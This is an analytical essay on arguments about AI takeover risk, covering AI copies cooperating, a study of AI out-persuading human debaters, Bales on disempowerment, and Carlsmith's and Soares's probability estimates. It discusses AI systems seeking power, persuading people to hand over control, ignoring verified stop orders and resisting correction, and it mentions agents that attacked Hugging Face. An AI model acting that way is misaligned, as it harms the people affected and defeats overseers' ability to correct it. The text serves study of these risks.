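Bales and colleagues point out that copying software is cheap, so the number of capable AI systems could grow quickly, and if the systems cooperated, they might gain power through numbers alone. Bales and colleagues call this "supernumerosity". It gives defenders of the risk argument an answer to Grace. The Manhattan Project is a good argument against a lone genius, but a hundred thousand copies of a good engineer, all sharing what they learned, would resemble that project much more than they would resemble von Neumann. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries on a message board, so large groups of copies can already cooperate to some extent.

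AI software is easy to copy, but every working copy also needs chips and electricity, and while people own the data centres, they decide how many copies run and what they work on. Grace adds that the important quantity is the total amount of work AI systems put into gaining power for themselves. If AI systems did as much work as 10 million people and spent a thousandth of it on gaining power, that would equal the full-time work of 10,000 people, about the staff of a large intelligence agency. If they did as much work as 10,000 people, the same fraction would equal the work of only ten. Grace thinks that if the total amount of AI work grows slowly, people will have had a lot of practice at stopping small attempts to gain power before a large one is possible.

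### Whether machines can talk people into things

A machine that lacks money and legal rights can still talk to people who have them. Grace listed many obstacles to a takeover, but thought persuasive machines might overcome these by convincing people to give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

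*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports the largest test so far of AI against skilled persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations with AI systems or humans. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the AI or human argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

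The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. None of the 275 humans tested in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. That narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

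The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restrictions, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the experiment, people who heard more claims changed their minds more, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI seems to win by saying more, faster, and it need not understand people more deeply to do so. This supports the critics' doubts about intelligence as a source of power, but it also supports the defenders' reply that speed could be enough. It also suggests a simple safeguard, which is to limit how much a machine can say to the people who supervise it.

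In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donating an extra 21 pence is a real action, but the stakes are far lower than in handing over a password or control of a power station, so the result is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

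Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision. A machine that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to people, who might stop listening, though it would have to persuade someone only once to get them to open a door.

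The participants were also online volunteers who had no reason to be on their guard. Security staff who know that a machine may try to manipulate them could be harder to persuade, and the experiments didn't include anyone like that.

### Taking power and being given it

Even if a machine gained a great deal of power, people might keep most of theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, warns against using "power" in two senses in the same argument. Instrumental convergence is about power to do things, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. If a researcher cures cancer, she becomes richer and her patients live longer. Power over others is different, because you lose something when someone has illegitimate power over you. Defenders of the risk argument therefore need a further reason to think that people will lose out when machines gain power to do things.

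He distinguishes three ways in which people could lose out.

- Domination: machines have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't do.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because machines have taken the land or energy they need.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

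Machines could take control without leaving people badly off. If they settled the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to us, people might live very well and still have no say in most of what happened. A machine that ran every large company might dominate its workers while paying them generously.

A machine might seek power over people to use their work or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A weak machine couldn't control people, and an extremely strong one would have little need to use their work or prevent their interference. He calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it may not exist. Outside it, people could still suffer if a very strong machine wanted the resources they live on. He thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are most likely if machines have goals that cover long periods and vast areas, so that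 they always want more.

A machine inside the zone might also prefer trade to force. If it attacked, people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and they might find allies among other advanced systems. Countries often trade with each other for similar reasons, since even the winner of a war suffers heavy losses. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's assumptions are true, but that the arguments for those assumptions are speculative and the question remains open.

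He is mainly concerned with machines that seize power, but people may also give it to them. Bales and colleagues mention armies that let AI control their drones because it does the job well. In these cases, a machine doesn't need to outwit anyone or even seek power. Most of the obstacles that Grace and Hanania describe don't apply, because the machine's owners provide the money, access and legal authority.

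On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this kind of transfer would be slow, but it isn't ruled out. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions made by someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-time chief executive. The post says that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labor, and asks what work will be left for them when machines do the mental work too.

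People can give a machine a job and still keep control of it. A company that lets AI run its warehouses can stop using it next month if its managers still know how to do the work. After ten years, the managers may have retired and the competitors may all depend on AI too, so taking the work back could ruin the company. Bales mentions a related possibility, that people will use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or direct. They could then be disenfranchised without any machine having tried to take control. That would be a serious loss, but in the standard argument, machines would seek power and people would fail to stop them.

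## Whether the steps stand or fall together

The standard argument needs all six of its steps, and critics have raised serious doubts about most of them. If the steps are doubtful for separate reasons, the doubts compound and the conclusion may be very unlikely. It is much more likely if one fact about how companies train AI would make several steps true at once.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to each step of its version of the argument. It estimates how likely certain AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. These systems make plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

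| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
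| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5 per cent. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit all six, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He warned readers not to put much weight on the figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

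Multiplying is valid here because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a 0.8 chance of reaching a wedding on time. If they travel separately and nothing else links their journeys, the chance that both are on time is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If they share a car, Ben will be on time whenever Anna is, so the chance is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. Multiplying works in both cases because the second number is Ben's chance given that Anna is on time. Thorstad restates the premises without these conditions. That doesn't matter when he asks whether each one is true, but we couldn't multiply the probabilities of his versions unless the premises were independent.

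We can also use Carlsmith's figures to measure how much the merger matters. If we knew for certain that companies could build such systems, the probability of the first premise would rise to 100 per cent and, with the other premises unchanged, the total would rise from about 5 to 8 per cent. If we were also certain about the incentives, the total would be about 10 per cent. Evidence of greater capability can raise the total further only if it also makes the later premises more likely, and critics of the merger doubt that it does.

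### Too many stages, or too few

Soares thinks 5 per cent is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around one half. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6 per cent, while three give 12.5 per cent, so the answer depends mainly on how many steps somebody chose to list.

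Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) quotes his explanation. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. He also thinks people don't realise how much they would learn if the early stages came true. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination "six stages of doom". Silver was probably imagining the Trump he knew at the outset when he estimated the later stages. But by winning the early contests, Trump would have shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chances in the later ones should have been higher. The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

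Kaufman accepts that people can misuse the method but defends it. Businesses use it to predict how many customers will get through all the steps of a purchase, and he says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. Carlsmith adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many conditions must hold. For example, it makes sense to count the stages in a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

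Stages are also easy to miss in a story. If a machine breaks into a bank, hires a laboratory and releases a virus, each detail makes the plot easier to picture, but it is also another thing that has to happen. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog has made a similar point about AI, arguing that even if things have a 90 per cent chance of going wrong at each of five stages, the chance that they go wrong at all five is only 59 per cent. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accuses him of the multiple-stage fallacy, but also quotes his defence that people often make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all.

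One way to check for the fallacy is to change the number of stages and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which give 4.6 per cent. If the number of stages had been driving his estimate, halving it should have made the estimate about eight times as high, but the estimate fell slightly. This check isn't independent, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his figures consistent. Soares got 77 per cent from the three-premise version and 69 per cent from the six-premise one, so the extra stages did lower his answer a little. But the two men's estimates are far apart on both versions, and most of that gap must come from their views of the premises. Carlsmith gives 20 per cent to the last of the three, that misaligned systems in use would disempower people on a catastrophic scale, while Soares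 gives it 95.

Soares also objects that Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on a long list of conditions, so that survival requires only one of them to fail. He suggests that survival might instead require all of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival would be only 22.5 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but he does think the conditions for survival are the demanding ones. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which he posted as So8res, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90 per cent.

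Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if at least one of the three conditions was missing. If they did so 40 per cent of the time, for example, their overall chance of survival would be about 54 per cent. A list of conditions is therefore only as good as the case that each one is necessary. Carlsmith's list does fairly well, because it is hard to imagine machines disempowering all of humanity without first doing a great deal of damage. The premise about incentives is less secure, since he himself notes that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

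### One cause behind several steps

If we take capability for granted, five steps of the standard argument remain. If those steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the chance that all five hold is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

Now suppose we could be living in either of two kinds of world, which we think equally likely. In the first, the usual ways of training capable machines also tend to make them dangerous, and each step has a 0.95 chance of holding. In the second, they don't, and each step has a 0.25 chance. The overall probability of each step is still 0.6, but all five steps hold about 77 per cent of the time in the first kind of world and about 0.1 per cent in the second, which makes about 39 per cent overall. The conclusion is about five times as likely as it would be if the steps were independent, even though each step considered alone is just as doubtful as before.

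We can get the same answer by multiplying. The first step has a probability of 60 per cent. If it holds, we are probably in the dangerous kind of world, so the probability of the second step rises to 80 per cent. The remaining three have probabilities of about 90, 94 and 95 per cent, and the product of all five is 39 per cent. Carlsmith's method therefore works even when steps share a cause, provided that he adjusts the probability of each step for the steps before it instead of using 60 per cent for all five.

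Carlsmith's probabilities fall to 40 per cent at the third premise and again at the fifth, rather than climbing like this, because he sees new obstacles there. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising the fifth, since in worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may often disempower everyone too. Raising that figure from 40 to 80 per cent would double his overall probability to about 10 per cent.

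So the causal form of the merger matters even if the conceptual form fails. If the process that makes machines capable also makes them dangerous in several other ways, critics can't treat their doubts about each step as independent. How much this matters depends on how strong the shared cause is. If each step had a 0.65 chance of holding in one kind of world and 0.55 in the other, the chance of all of them holding would still be about 8 per cent.

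A shared cause can also help the critics. In the stronger example, finding that the first step was false would lower the chance that we were in the dangerous kind of world from 50 to about 6 per cent, and the probability of the next step from 60 to about 29 per cent. Good evidence against agency would then also count against power-seeking and resistance to correction.

Steps can also be linked only through our reasons for believing them. Asked what might connect his premises, Carlsmith suggested sudden progress in AI, a generally incompetent civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general. The last is a link of this kind because if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about the early steps, we would have more reason to trust him about the later ones. Thorstad points out another between Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, which people usually defend by appealing to instrumental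 convergence. A good objection to instrumental convergence would therefore weaken the case for both.

Sometimes one step makes the next less likely. If an AI system did enormous damage, governments might ban similar systems before anything worse happened. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power. Soares expects people to waste any such warning, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic, after which he saw little prospect of a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. He also doubts that there would be a warning, because he thinks few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith and Soares disagree here mostly about governments and the pace of progress, and very little about what AI systems would want.

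### Looking for the common cause

The most plausible common cause is training for success on long, open-ended tasks. If a company trains a system to run small businesses and rewards it only for the profit after a year, the training will strengthen whatever raised profits. That probably includes carrying on after setbacks, which Soares describes as wanting. It may also include caring more about profit than about customers, getting a bigger budget, and avoiding interruptions. The same reward would then make the steps about agency, goals, power and correction all more likely.

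A shared cause would affect the control step less, because control depends partly on computer security and on what people do. If only the other four steps in the example shared a cause, and control had an independent probability of 0.6, the probability of all five steps would be about 25 per cent instead of 39.

Companies also train their systems to follow instructions and to stop when told, which could break the link between persistence and the rest. Carlsmith thinks training hard against observable power-seeking might help a lot. Soares expects that developers who catch a system making murderous plans will retrain it until such plans stop appearing in their tests, but that the underlying tendency will remain.

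To help settle this, researchers could give several copies of one model different amounts of training on long tasks, keeping everything else the same. Comparing models from different companies isn't enough, because they also differ in size, safety training and much else. The researchers could then measure how long each copy persists after a setback, how often it takes money or access that the job doesn't require, and how often it ignores a stop order it has verified. If all three increased with the amount of training, that would be good evidence for a common cause. If only persistence increased, a company could have an AI system organise its conference without much reason to fear the other two behaviours.

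In a second experiment, researchers could change one tendency and see whether the others changed too. They could train some of the copies to accept stop orders, then check whether those copies also took fewer resources and whether they could still finish long jobs. If accepting correction always made the copies much worse at hard tasks, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that accepting correction is unnatural for a powerful intelligence. If it barely affected their performance and they also accepted correction in unfamiliar situations, the claim would look wrong. In either experiment, the copies with the most training might also be the best at recognising a test, so researchers would need to compare the results with records of ordinary use.

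The most capable models didn't misbehave the most in the workplace tests, but this doesn't rule out a common cause, because those models may also have had the most safety training. If long tasks push a model towards seeking power and safety training pushes it back, the two effects could roughly cancel out in today's best models. We would then see the link between capability and power-seeking again whenever a company gave a model more long tasks and less safety training.
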